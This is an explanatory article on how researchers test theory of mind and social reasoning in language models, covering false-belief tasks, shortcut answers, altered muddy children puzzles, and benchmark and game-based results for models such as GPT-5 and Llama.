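# Rationality, counterfactual reasoning, perspective switching and flexibility as tests of social reasoning in AI

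## What tests of social reasoning measure, and why one score is not enough

Social reasoning means working out what others think, want or will do, and using that to decide how to respond or act. It draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour. The term dates from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Some researchers now prefer "mentalizing" because, as the researcher François Quesque told The Transmitter, people either have a theory or lack one, but they can be better or worse at reading minds. The AI literature uses both terms.

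Psychologists devised the classic tests of theory of mind for young children. In the past few years, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict text. Many of these models score as well as adults, but their scores are hard to interpret because a model can reach the right answer without reasoning about anyone's mind. One remedy is to test separately the component abilities that social tasks seem to require. Four candidates are rationality, counterfactual reasoning, perspective switching and cognitive flexibility.

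### The false-belief task

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most work on theory of mind in machines has relied on a single kind of test, the false-belief task. In this task, the experimenter asks what someone with a mistaken belief about a situation will think or do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, replying to Premack and Woodruff, pointed out why the belief has to be false. A prediction based on what a person believes differs from one based on the state of the world only when the belief is false. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates this with a piece of chocolate in a basket. An observer who sees somebody hunting for food can predict that they will look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what they believe.

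Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first such task for children in 1983. In the version that became standard, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to correctly choose the basket, while younger children tend to choose the box, where the chocolate really is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

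The other common form uses a misleading container. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube, asks what is in it, and opens it to reveal a pencil. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was inside before it was opened, or what someone who has seen only the closed tube will think is inside. Three-year-olds often get this wrong too, answering "a pencil."

### The early claims about language models

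To test a language model, researchers write the scene as a short story instead of acting it out with puppets, and have the model complete a sentence about it. In March 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported results on 40 such tasks in a working paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them. A version from January 2022, davinci-002, solved 70%, performing as well as six-year-olds.

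After critics objected to the method, Kosinski rebuilt the test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model has to finish a sentence about where John will look for it. Each false-belief story has three close variants in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn. Kosinski also added a copy of each of these four stories with the key words swapped, so that the bag holds chocolate and the label reads "popcorn". A model got credit for a task only if it answered both questions correctly for all eight stories.

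The older models' scores fell sharply. Davinci-002, which had supposedly performed at the level of a six-year-old, solved 5%. Its successor, davinci-003, went from 90% on the original items to 60% after Kosinski revised them, and to 20% once the true-belief stories also counted. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did much better, solving 75%, again about the level of a six-year-old, but that overall score combines 90% on the container tasks with 60% on the moved-object tasks.

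A year later, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, giving several tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and human participants. Both the models and the people scored almost perfectly on false belief. GPT-4 also scored higher than people on irony, hints and stories about things like misdirection. It scored lower only on faux pas, where a character says something hurtful without knowing it. For example, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's new curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them.

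The faux pas results show that a score alone can mislead about whether a model can infer what a character knows. GPT-4 scored badly because it nearly always answered that the story left unclear whether Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2-70B had beaten the humans on the original test, but further checks suggested that it was inclined to call characters ignorant whatever the story, so it may have been unable to draw the inference.

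### Why a right answer is ambiguous

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. A well-known shortcut for the moved-object story is to assume that people look for things where they last saw them. Anyone who follows that rule will predict that Sally looks in the basket, without attributing any belief to her. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, raise this objection to using the Sally story with language models.

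On Kosinski's stricter version of the test, the rule that people expect an object to be where they last saw it works for the original cat story, the variant in which John watches Mark move the cat, and the one in which Mark takes the cat out and then puts it back. It fails only when Mark phones John to tell him the cat has been moved, because John last saw the cat in the basket but now expects it in the box. A model using only this rule would score zero, since it had to get every scenario right to earn credit. If the rule were extended to "where they last saw it or last heard it was", it would pass them all. Tracking what John has seen and heard this closely may or may not still count as a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the score.

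The container story calls for a different rule, because Sam has never seen what is in the bag. Developmental psychologists used this difference in a dispute about whether infants understand false beliefs. In *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task* (Buttelmann, Over and colleagues, 2014), an adult reached for a box that had pictures of toy blocks on it but held a spoon. Two thirds of the infants handed her a block if she had been out of the room when the spoon was revealed, and two thirds handed her a spoon if she had seen it. Buttelmann and colleagues argue that an infant would need three separate rules to pass both this test and the moved-object test, whereas belief attribution alone would be enough for both. This is a strong argument about eighteen-month-olds, but a weaker one about a system trained on a large part of the written internet, which could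 learn three rules as easily as one.

A model may also answer from memory, since the Sally story appears in many textbooks and articles and the model may have seen it, with the answer, in training. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using new stories. Kosinski had them written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of published test items, and GPT-4 did no worse on them than on the originals. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a model could still recognise the structure that the new stories share with the old ones.

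*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares the problem to a program that multiplies only by looking up products in a table, and adds an entry each time it gets one wrong. Its score climbs steadily, but it never learns to multiply. Companies that update a model after critics publish its failures may produce the same illusion of progress. The paper also describes how a model can use general knowledge as a shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there.

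Experimenters have two main tools against these problems. One is the control task, which makes the same other demands but does not need the ability under test. In the stories where Sam looks inside the bag, for example, the right answer is what the bag contains, so a model that always answers as if the character is mistaken will get them wrong. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) builds hundreds of such pairs of test and control stories. In one pair, a colleague swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk, and a single sentence states whether the barista notices.

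An altered task changes a known task so that a memorised answer is wrong or so that it tests one component ability on its own. In the best-known example, from 2023, Tomer Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent and found that GPT-3.5 still predicted that people would believe the label.

Wrong answers need the same careful interpretation. A model might fail the transparent bag task because it does not connect "transparent" with "can see inside", which is a gap in everyday physical knowledge. Such knowledge is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability it tests. These demands also cause people to fail. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, human participants failed on half of a set of altered false-belief stories. Bloom and German make a similar argument about young children. Three-year-olds fail the Sally task, but they also fail when asked what an old photograph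 shows after the scene has changed, a question that does not involve beliefs.

Some newer language models, called reasoning models, are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Testers can also examine these steps, known as the reasoning trace. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that the extra steps improve performance on various tasks that involve logic. A trace may include a line that looks like theory of mind, such as "John was away, so he does not know", but a model could write the same line by repeating a pattern from the many worked examples in its training data.

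### Four abilities in one evening

Suppose that friends have planned a surprise party for Ana at her flat on Friday at seven, because she always comes straight home from work. On Friday afternoon she mentions to one of them, Tom, that she is going to the gym first and will be back at nine. Tom needs at least four things to rescue the evening:

- Rationality is choosing the action that best serves one's goals given one's beliefs, including beliefs about others, so Tom, who expects the guests to turn up at seven unless they hear otherwise, messages them all to come later.
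- Counterfactual reasoning is working out what would happen if some fact were different, as when Tom considers begging Ana to skip the gym and realises that she would suspect something.
- Perspective switching is moving between one's own view and another's without mixing up what each knows, and Tom has to remember that Ana knows about the gym but not the party, while the guests know about the party but not the gym.
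- Cognitive flexibility is dropping a rule that no longer fits and adopting one that does, which for Tom means giving up "Ana is home by seven on Fridays".

If the party fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which of the four abilities was at fault. Tom may have forgotten that the guests hadn't heard the news, or he may have heard it himself and stuck to the old plan out of habit. A single percentage on a test of social reasoning also doesn't show which ability failed. And on an ordinary Friday, Tom could have managed just by following a routine of inviting people for seven, turning off the lights and waiting, which would have worked until the day Ana went to the gym.

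### What happens when the pattern breaks

Assistants and software agents often face changed plans, so it matters whether a good score came from the ability being tested or from a shortcut. Moore and colleagues tested this with a game in which players chose which facts to disclose to persuade a partner to accept one of three policy proposals. The partner was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its preferences. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, excelled when the game displayed the partner's preferences and the information it already had. When o3 had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both conditions. With human partners, o3 still persuaded more successfully than people did, probably because humans, unlike the program, respond to rhetoric.

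Answering questions about a story also differs from acting in one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, for instance so that Liam has a false belief about where Ava is. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief goals were about an eighth of its odds on matching questions. GPT-5, from August 2025, did about equally well on both. It succeeded on roughly 80% of all the acting tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, but its results varied more than theirs with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding reception.

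Repeated games make it harder for a model to rely on a familiar story, because the opponent reacts to its moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 adjusted to more and less sophisticated opponents at rock-paper-scissors and outplayed people. The study also used a game in which an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, to predict the employer's move before choosing raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than coin tosses.

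## How a social task is broken into component abilities

Task analysis identifies what a person or model must do to solve a task correctly. The tester lists each of these steps, along with the mistake a solver would make without it. The tester then writes versions of the task in which that mistake leads to a wrong answer.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) breaks social reasoning into component abilities using two-sentence stories. In each story, someone is unaware of a fact, such as a hidden defect in a product they are buying. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the stories avoid verbs like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer from common sense that the person doesn't know. Separate questions cover what the person is aware of, what they will do, and how to judge what they did.

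Gu and colleagues report a gap between inferring what someone knows and applying it. Suppose a shopper takes a carton of sour milk off the shelf. A model might correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, but then predict that she will put it back instead of paying for it. A tester who asked only what she would do next couldn't distinguish this model from one that assumed she could tell the milk was sour.

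Testers can also ask models for the steps directly. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models extract the beliefs from a story and then label them. Every model was worse at extracting the characters' beliefs than at extracting plain facts about the story.

The drawback of asking for each step is that it reveals the steps to the model, as the instruction to predict the employer's move did for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An altered task keeps nearly the same wording, so it reveals less and the model has to work out the steps itself.

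Researchers who study people face the same problem. Nearly all high-functioning autistic adults pass a standard false-belief test, according to Neuroscience News' *Autism and Theory of Mind*, so the test shows little about which part of theory of mind gives them trouble. A team led by Adolphs and Stanley therefore designed a more complex test, about a player who must decide whether to donate money to charity.

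### The muddy children puzzle

The steps in a social task are easier to see in a logic puzzle than in a story, because the reader can check each one. Three children, Alice, Bob and Cath, have been playing outside, and only Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the other two faces but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, and asks anyone who knows whether they are muddy to step forward. He then keeps repeating the request. In the standard version, given in van Ditmarsch's *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026), the children all know these rules and are "perfect logicians".

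In round 1, Alice sees mud only on Bob and can't tell whether she is muddy too, so she stays where she is. Bob sees mud only on Alice and stays for the same reason. Cath sees mud on both of them but can't tell whether she is muddy too, so she also stays.

Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen two clean faces. He had just heard that at least one child was muddy, so he would have known it was him and stepped forward in round 1. He did not, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and both step forward in round 2. Cath then knows that she is clean, because if she had been muddy, Alice and Bob would each have seen two muddy faces and needed another round. She steps forward in round 3.

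Logicians get the same result by crossing out possibilities. Each child is either muddy or clean, which makes eight combinations.

| Moment | Combinations still possible | Who can now tell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | All eight | Nobody |
| After he says "at least one" | The seven with some mud | Nobody |
| After nobody moves in round 1 | Alice and Bob muddy; Alice and Cath; Bob and Cath; all three | Alice and Bob |
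| After Alice and Bob step forward in round 2 | Alice and Bob muddy | All three |

The silence in round 1 rules out the three combinations with a single muddy child, because that child would have stepped forward. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Cath is clean, which fits only one of the four remaining combinations.

The father's statement tells Alice something new about what Bob knows, even though each child can already see some mud. Before the father speaks, Alice doesn't know whether Bob can see any, because if her own face is clean, Bob is looking at two clean faces. Once the father has spoken in front of everyone, she knows that Bob knows somebody is muddy, and her argument fails without that.

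Van Ditmarsch traces one version of the puzzle to a 1942 book by Maurice Kraitchik, in which three philosophers wake from a nap with painted faces and laugh at each other until one realises that his own face is painted too. That version doesn't explain why he realises this before the other two, who have the same evidence. In the muddy children version, the father's repeated question solves this problem by making the children respond simultaneously, so that each silence is evidence for everyone. This version is now standard in the literature on the logic of knowledge, and a language model's training data probably includes the puzzle and its solution many times.

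### Where the four abilities come in

Alice needs perspective switching to work out what Bob sees, because she can see the mud on his forehead and he can't. A solver that mixed up the two views would predict that Bob knows he is muddy and will step forward at once.

Alice needs counterfactual reasoning to suppose that she is clean and follow the consequences. Van Ditmarsch describes the solutions in the older versions as reasoning by counterfactuals. Strictly speaking, Alice doesn't know at first that the supposition is false. She learns this because it implies something that didn't happen.

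Rationality matters mainly because Alice must assume that Bob is rational. His silence is informative only if he would have drawn the obvious conclusion and acted on it. The standard puzzle makes this assumption easy by stating that all the children are perfect logicians. Alice must also be rational herself, but only in the sense that she steps forward once she knows.

The muddy children puzzle barely tests cognitive flexibility. Alice changes her answer between rounds because she has new evidence, not because a rule has stopped working. A solver that had only memorised the answer for two muddy children in round 2 would get the puzzle right.

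The original puzzle therefore doesn't test flexibility, and it doesn't separate two of the other abilities. A solver will still answer "I don't know" in round 2 if it never supposes she is clean, or if it supposes this but doesn't expect Bob to act on what he knows.

### An altered version for each ability

A test of attributed rationality can change the puzzle so that Bob isn't paying attention and the others can see this. Alice then learns nothing from his staying put. She learns nothing from Cath's silence either, because Cath can see Bob's mud whether or not Alice is muddy. Alice should answer "I don't know" in round 2 and in every later round, but a solver repeating the standard argument will wrongly answer that she is muddy. A child who isn't listening arguably lacks information, not rationality, so a stricter version would have Bob hear everything and then step forward or stay put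 at random.

For perspective switching, suppose that a tree hides Alice from Bob, and everyone knows it. Bob can see only Cath, so he would stay put in round 1 whether Alice was muddy or clean. Alice again learns nothing from his silence and never finds out whether she is muddy. Bob still steps forward in round 2, because he can see that Cath is clean, and if he were clean too, Alice would have seen two clean faces and stepped forward in round 1. A solver that overlooked the tree would therefore still correctly answer when Bob steps forward, so the tester has to ask about Alice instead.

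In the version for counterfactual reasoning, the story is the same, but the question is what Bob would have done in round 1 if Alice had been clean. The correct answer is that he would have stepped forward, but a solver that sticks to the story as told will say that he would have stayed put. The question supplies the supposition that Alice has to think of for herself in the original, so a model could answer correctly even if it would never come up with that supposition itself. Answering also requires knowing what Bob can see and expecting him to act on it, so the question doesn't completely isolate counterfactual reasoning.

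To test flexibility, the father says that at least two children are muddy. Alice sees only one muddy face, so she must be the other muddy child, and she steps forward in round 1. A solver that sticks to the familiar solution will have her wait until round 2. Alice doesn't need to think about Bob's mind here, so a failure to reason about Bob can't explain a wrong answer.

These versions need controls because the right answer when Bob isn't listening or can't see Alice is "I don't know", which an overcautious or confused model might give anyway. A similar bias may explain LLaMA2-70B's success on faux pas. A good control changes a single name. If Cath is the one not paying attention, or the tree hides Alice from Cath, the argument about Bob still works and Alice still steps forward in round 2. A model that has understood the puzzle will answer "muddy" when the sentence is about Cath and "I don't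 know" when it is about Bob. A similar control for the counterfactual question is to ask what Bob would have done in round 1 if Cath had also been muddy. He would still have stayed put.

### The general rule

The "at least two" version is one case of a formula. Suppose m children are muddy and the father says that at least q children are muddy, where 1 ≤ q ≤ m. Each muddy child sees m − 1 muddy faces.

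If m equals q, a muddy child sees one fewer muddy face than the father announced, so she concludes that she is muddy and steps forward in round 1.

If m is q + 1, she sees exactly q muddy faces. If she were clean, those q children would be the only muddy ones, and by the argument just given, they would have stepped forward in round 1. They did not, so in round 2 she knows that she is muddy.

The same step works again for each further muddy child. She waits for the round in which the others would have moved if she were clean, sees that they don't, and steps forward one round later. The muddy children therefore step forward in

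round m − q + 1

and the clean children follow in the next round. Van Ditmarsch proves the familiar case in which q is 1 and the formula gives round m. With five muddy children and "at least three", however, the right answer is round 3, and a solver that has memorised "round m" will say round 5.

A model could memorise the longer formula too, and would then pass every version in which only the numbers change, without reasoning about any of the children. To rule that out, a tester needs puzzles for which no formula exists, and changing who can see whom is one way to get them.

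### How models do on altered puzzles

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine models on 1,400 puzzles of this type, varying the story and the lines of sight separately. Three of the seven stories are classics: the muddy children, wise men guessing the colour of their hats, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour. Gabay and colleagues invented the other four, including one in which a coach gives each gymnast a list showing which of the others reached the final.

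Every puzzle has ten characters, and the model plays one of them. In half of the puzzles, everyone sees everyone else. These puzzles cover the possible combinations of m and q, so answering "round m" is often wrong. In the other half, a random grid determines who sees whom, and there is no formula for the answer. The announcement in these puzzles is always "at least eight", and the model has to answer in round 3, the earliest round that requires reasoning about what the characters conclude from one another.

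The prompt gives the model the announcement, what its character can see, and everyone's answers in earlier rounds. The model then answers whether its character is muddy (or has a blue hat, or reached the final) by choosing "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Gabay and colleagues ask the question only in the first round in which the character can work out the answer, so repeating the character's earlier "I don't know" is never correct.

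Five of the nine models scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle with full view, which is about chance, so Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. One of them, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, answered "No" 99% of the time. More surprisingly, the five included Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the study, at 46%. The instructions may explain this, because they told models to write the answer before the explanation, and a model that didn't reason before replying therefore had to answer without working through the puzzle. The four remaining models are all reasoning models.

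| Model | Classic stories, full view | New stories, full view | Classic stories, partial view | New stories, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to puzzles where the answer is "Yes" and those where it is "No", and penalises both wrong and missed answers. Guessing randomly between "Yes" and "No" would score about 0.5. But a model that answered "I don't know" two thirds of the time and got everything else right would also score 0.5, so middling results are hard to interpret. GPT-5-nano's 0.08 is far below the score for guessing, so it must have answered "I don't know" very often or systematically swapped "Yes" and "No".

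With full view, changing the story made almost no difference to the four models' scores. The models were not relying on a memorised solution tied to muddy foreheads, and they also handled announcements other than "at least one". Gabay and colleagues think the models were using "pattern-based reasoning", in which a model recognises a problem as a variant of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. Memorisation is then the extreme case, in which the model has seen the same problem before. On this account, the scores collapse under partial view because the template no longer fits.

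A model could pass the puzzles with full view in an even simpler way. Because of how Gabay and colleagues chose the round, the answer is "No" whenever the muddy children have already said that they know, and "Yes" whenever nobody has. A model could happen to follow this rule without counting anything, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem.

The collapse is ambiguous too, because partial view adds a lot of bookkeeping. With ten characters and "at least eight", 56 combinations are possible. A solver working from first principles has to go through them and work out what each character would have known in rounds 1 and 2, given what that character can see. Gabay and colleagues reply that the same procedure solves both kinds of puzzle. That is true, but when everyone can see everyone, a solver can skip the procedure and use the formula. With partial view, a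 model might understand what to do and still lose track halfway. Gabay and colleagues suggest giving models an external memory in future work, which would help to settle this. A control task with an equally large grid and as many eliminations, but no reasoning about what characters know, would also help.

Comparing the classic and new stories under partial view gives better evidence of template use. The puzzles are logically identical, yet GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the classics and 0.56 on the new stories. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the familiar setting triggers misleading associations. GPT-5-nano did better on the classics, which they interpret as reliance on familiar templates. All four models in the table date from 2025, so the study doesn't show how the leading models of December 2026 would do.

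### Other ways to divide the subject

Most theory of mind benchmarks sort their questions by the mental state involved, not by what the solver has to do. A common starting point is ATOMS (Abilities in the Theory-of-Mind Space), which Beaudoin and colleagues published in 2020 to organise tests for young children. It lists 39 abilities under seven headings: emotion, desire, intention, percept (what someone can see or otherwise sense), knowledge, belief and non-literal communication.

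*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests 31 of these abilities with 2,860 multiple-choice questions. Eight established psychological tests, including false belief and faux pas, covered only 19 of the 31, so the researchers wrote extra questions for the other 12, such as understanding that someone can hide an emotion. The best GPT-4 version averaged 75.3% across the eight tests, compared with 85.4% for a group of graduate students. It beat the students on false belief, so a benchmark limited to that test would have put the model ahead.

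Chen and colleagues left out the percept heading because it requires visual cues. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) restored it by describing the scenes in words. The benchmark tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025 on 8,513 items from 46 kinds of task. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. Most results for emotion, desire and non-literal communication fell between 80% and 95%, but the median for percept was about 20%.

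Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. A median below that suggests something was drawing the models to a wrong option. Tong and colleagues attribute the failure to difficulty in telling one's own view from someone else's. Some of these tasks also require spatial reasoning, though, and the models had to reply with a single letter, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if they could work through the scene before answering.

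CogToM also shows the limits of sorting tasks by mental state. The models averaged about 95% on its Multiple Desires task but around 60% on its Yummy-yucky Task, which tests whether a solver understands that people's preferences differ and on which Llama-2-7B scored less than 20%. Both tasks come under desire, but they evidently make different demands. Similarly, the original muddy children puzzle and the version with the tree are both about knowledge, and that heading wouldn't show why a model solved one and failed the other.

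Social reasoning can also be divided into stages. Before working out what somebody thinks, a solver has to decide whether the task requires thinking about minds, and how many layers deep to go. If only Alice and Bob are muddy and the father says "at least two", Alice only has to count. If he says "at least one", she has to consider what Bob would conclude. If Cath were muddy as well, Alice would have to consider what Bob would expect Cath to do. In general, when m children are muddy and the father says "at least q", a muddy child needs m − q layers. Most tests don't measure this decision, because a question like "Where will Sally look?" already makes it clear that somebody's belief matters. A model could do well on such questions and still fail to notice, during another task, that a colleague hasn't heard the news.

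*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats theory of mind as one of four parts of "social awareness", along with inferring implied meaning, knowing cultural norms and recognising social cues. Social awareness is itself one of the benchmark's four dimensions, next to metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness and situational awareness. Across 18 models, scores varied more within each dimension than they did overall, and Li and colleagues conclude that total scores hide important gaps. Averaging explains part of this difference, since an average of several scores varies less than the scores themselves unless they all rise and fall together.

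Other lists of component abilities come from research using games. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted two classic psychology experiments to a game to measure three theory of mind abilities. The reasoning models they tested did significantly worse on these than older models. *Beyond Survival* (2025) scores models on five dimensions of social ability using social deduction games, in which players try to work out each other's secret roles. About half of the models scored below 0.50, with clear weaknesses in deception and counterfactual reasoning.

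Researchers have not agreed on a list of components. Chen and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both started from ATOMS, but the first group listed 31 abilities and the second listed 36. None of these schemes consists of rationality, counterfactual reasoning, perspective switching and cognitive flexibility, although *Beyond Survival* does single out counterfactual reasoning. The case for using these four is practical, because each suggests a small change to a task that changes either the right answer or the question. That makes them convenient to test, but it doesn't establish that a model or a person has four separate abilities.

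## Rationality: acting well on what one believes about others

Being rational is different from expecting other people to be rational and from playing the equilibrium of a game, though these are easy to confuse. Rock, paper, scissors shows the difference.

Suppose a win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and one player has chosen Rock in every round so far. The rational choice for an opponent who believes this will continue is Paper, which earns 100 points over the next 100 rounds if the belief is right.

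A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In rock, paper, scissors, both players do this by choosing at random, with each move equally likely. Someone who plays this way averages zero points against any opponent, so nobody can take advantage of them. But against a player who always chooses Rock, they miss out on about 100 points they could have won by playing Paper.

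Attributing rationality to the Rock player would also be a mistake. A rational person who kept losing to Paper would switch to Scissors. An opponent who expected that would move to Rock, and would then draw every round because the player keeps choosing Rock. In the muddy children puzzle, everyone is assumed to be a perfect logician, but in most social situations people have to judge how rational each person is.

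### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, set language models against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. Common open-source models picked the three moves about equally often. They played the equilibrium strategy instead of responding to the opponent's repeated move. Yet when asked to predict the opponent's next move, the models were nearly always right.

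Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind. In this game, they measure it by the share of moves a model predicts correctly. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a partner. They measure it by regret, which is what the best possible responses would have earned minus what the model earned. If r(t) is the model's reward in round t and r*(t) is the reward for the best response, then over T rounds

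regret = [r*(1) − r(1)] + [r*(2) − r(2)] + … + [r*(T) − r(T)]

Against an opponent who always plays the same move, regret per round is 0 for a player who always wins, about 1 for one who plays each move equally often, and 2 for one who always loses.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
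| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The learning program is not a language model. It tries out moves and keeps a table of how well each one pays.

These models made their predictions in response to a separate prompt, so they may not have had the predictions available when choosing a move. Riemer and colleagues tested this by having Mixtral predict first and then choose with its prediction included in the prompt. Its predictions were 92% correct, but its regret was still 0.64. They then gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. Its regret was 0.24, about three times that of the learning program, which had to learn everything from experience. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward lowered Llama-3 70B's regret to 0.15.

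When Riemer and colleagues kept that instruction but removed the record of earlier rounds, regret jumped to 1.28, worse than choosing at random. The model had the opponent's next move and the payoff table, so it only had to look up the best reply, not infer anything about the opponent.

Some failures in the study were of a different kind. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, removing the history from the prompt cut Llama-3's regret from 0.77 to 0.21. Riemer and colleagues think the core problem is keeping track of a long prompt, which is an auxiliary demand.

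Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found the reverse pattern. Its regret against the unchanging opponent was 0.07, slightly lower than the learning program's, but it predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves correctly. Following its own predictions would have raised its regret to 0.54. They find this puzzling. One possible explanation is that a player, like the learning program, can discover that Paper keeps winning without forming any view about the opponent's next move.

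Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by what a player achieves, so they accept that it doesn't require an explicit model of anyone's mind. Under this definition, a player who just repeats whatever won last time has functional theory of mind against an unchanging opponent. A model could use this shortcut to pass a test meant to show whether it reasons about other minds.

The shortcut is less reliable against partners who base their moves on the model's own earlier moves. Against these partners, the DeepSeek model did very well in a coordination game, with a regret of 0.05, but its regret was 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors and 4.79 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learning program's regret was 0.25.

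All of these models date from early 2025 or before. GPT-5 later succeeded at rock, paper, scissors in the study by Sohail and colleagues, which suggests that leading models no longer show the simplest form of this failure.

### Objections to the distinction

Some researchers think an AI system should play the equilibrium, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues agree that this is best when every player is an AI system that plays optimally. But people don't play optimally, and a system that ignores this gives up rewards it could have earned. This reply is most convincing when the system and the person are working together. In a competition, a system that adapts to a person's weaknesses is exploiting that person. Riemer and colleagues support guardrails against this, and argue that the risk makes measuring functional theory of mind more important.

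Another objection is that prediction is enough if a human makes the decisions. Riemer and colleagues accept this for some uses, but point out that people usually want a recommendation too. They also argue that anyone deciding how much freedom to give a system needs to know how it acts, and that its predictions are a poor guide to this.

Training could also fix the problem, since even a simple learning program can learn to play these games well, and Riemer and colleagues agree. But most companies don't retrain their models for each user, so a deployed model has to adapt to a new person from the conversation alone.

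They also defend the word "broken" in their title because a good prediction score can mislead people into giving a model responsibilities it can't handle. Their results do show that prediction scores are a poor guide to how well a model acts. That is a reason to add tests of action, but a prediction test can still measure prediction well.

### Acting on a partner's knowledge

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind to teams of AI agents in a simulated 3D house. Unlike an opponent who always plays Rock, each agent has private information for the others to reason about. Each can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach that cabinet.

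The functional measure is whether the team completes the task, meaning that everything in the house ends up in the required state. The literal measure is how well each agent answers questions at the end about what another agent knows. To make sure that agents don't fail just because they can't find their way around or handle objects, Juneja and colleagues first run each task with everyone's private information revealed and discard any that the agents fail.

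Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, attempted a standard and a hard set of tasks. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts, yet the models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 45.0% is an average over single attempts. The average task completion rate over single attempts was about 5%.

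The gap also depends on how Juneja and colleagues built the hard set. A coding agent wrote the tasks, using existing ones as examples. For the hard set, 90% of these examples were tasks that leading models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This pushes the hard set towards tasks that models fail to complete, whether or not they also do badly on the belief questions. On the standard set, the seven models averaged about 19% on both task completion and belief questions. Gemini-Pro completed tasks more often than it answered the belief questions correctly (39.2% against 27.5%).

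Timing may also contribute. The belief questions come at the end, when an agent may know more about its partners than it did when it had to act.

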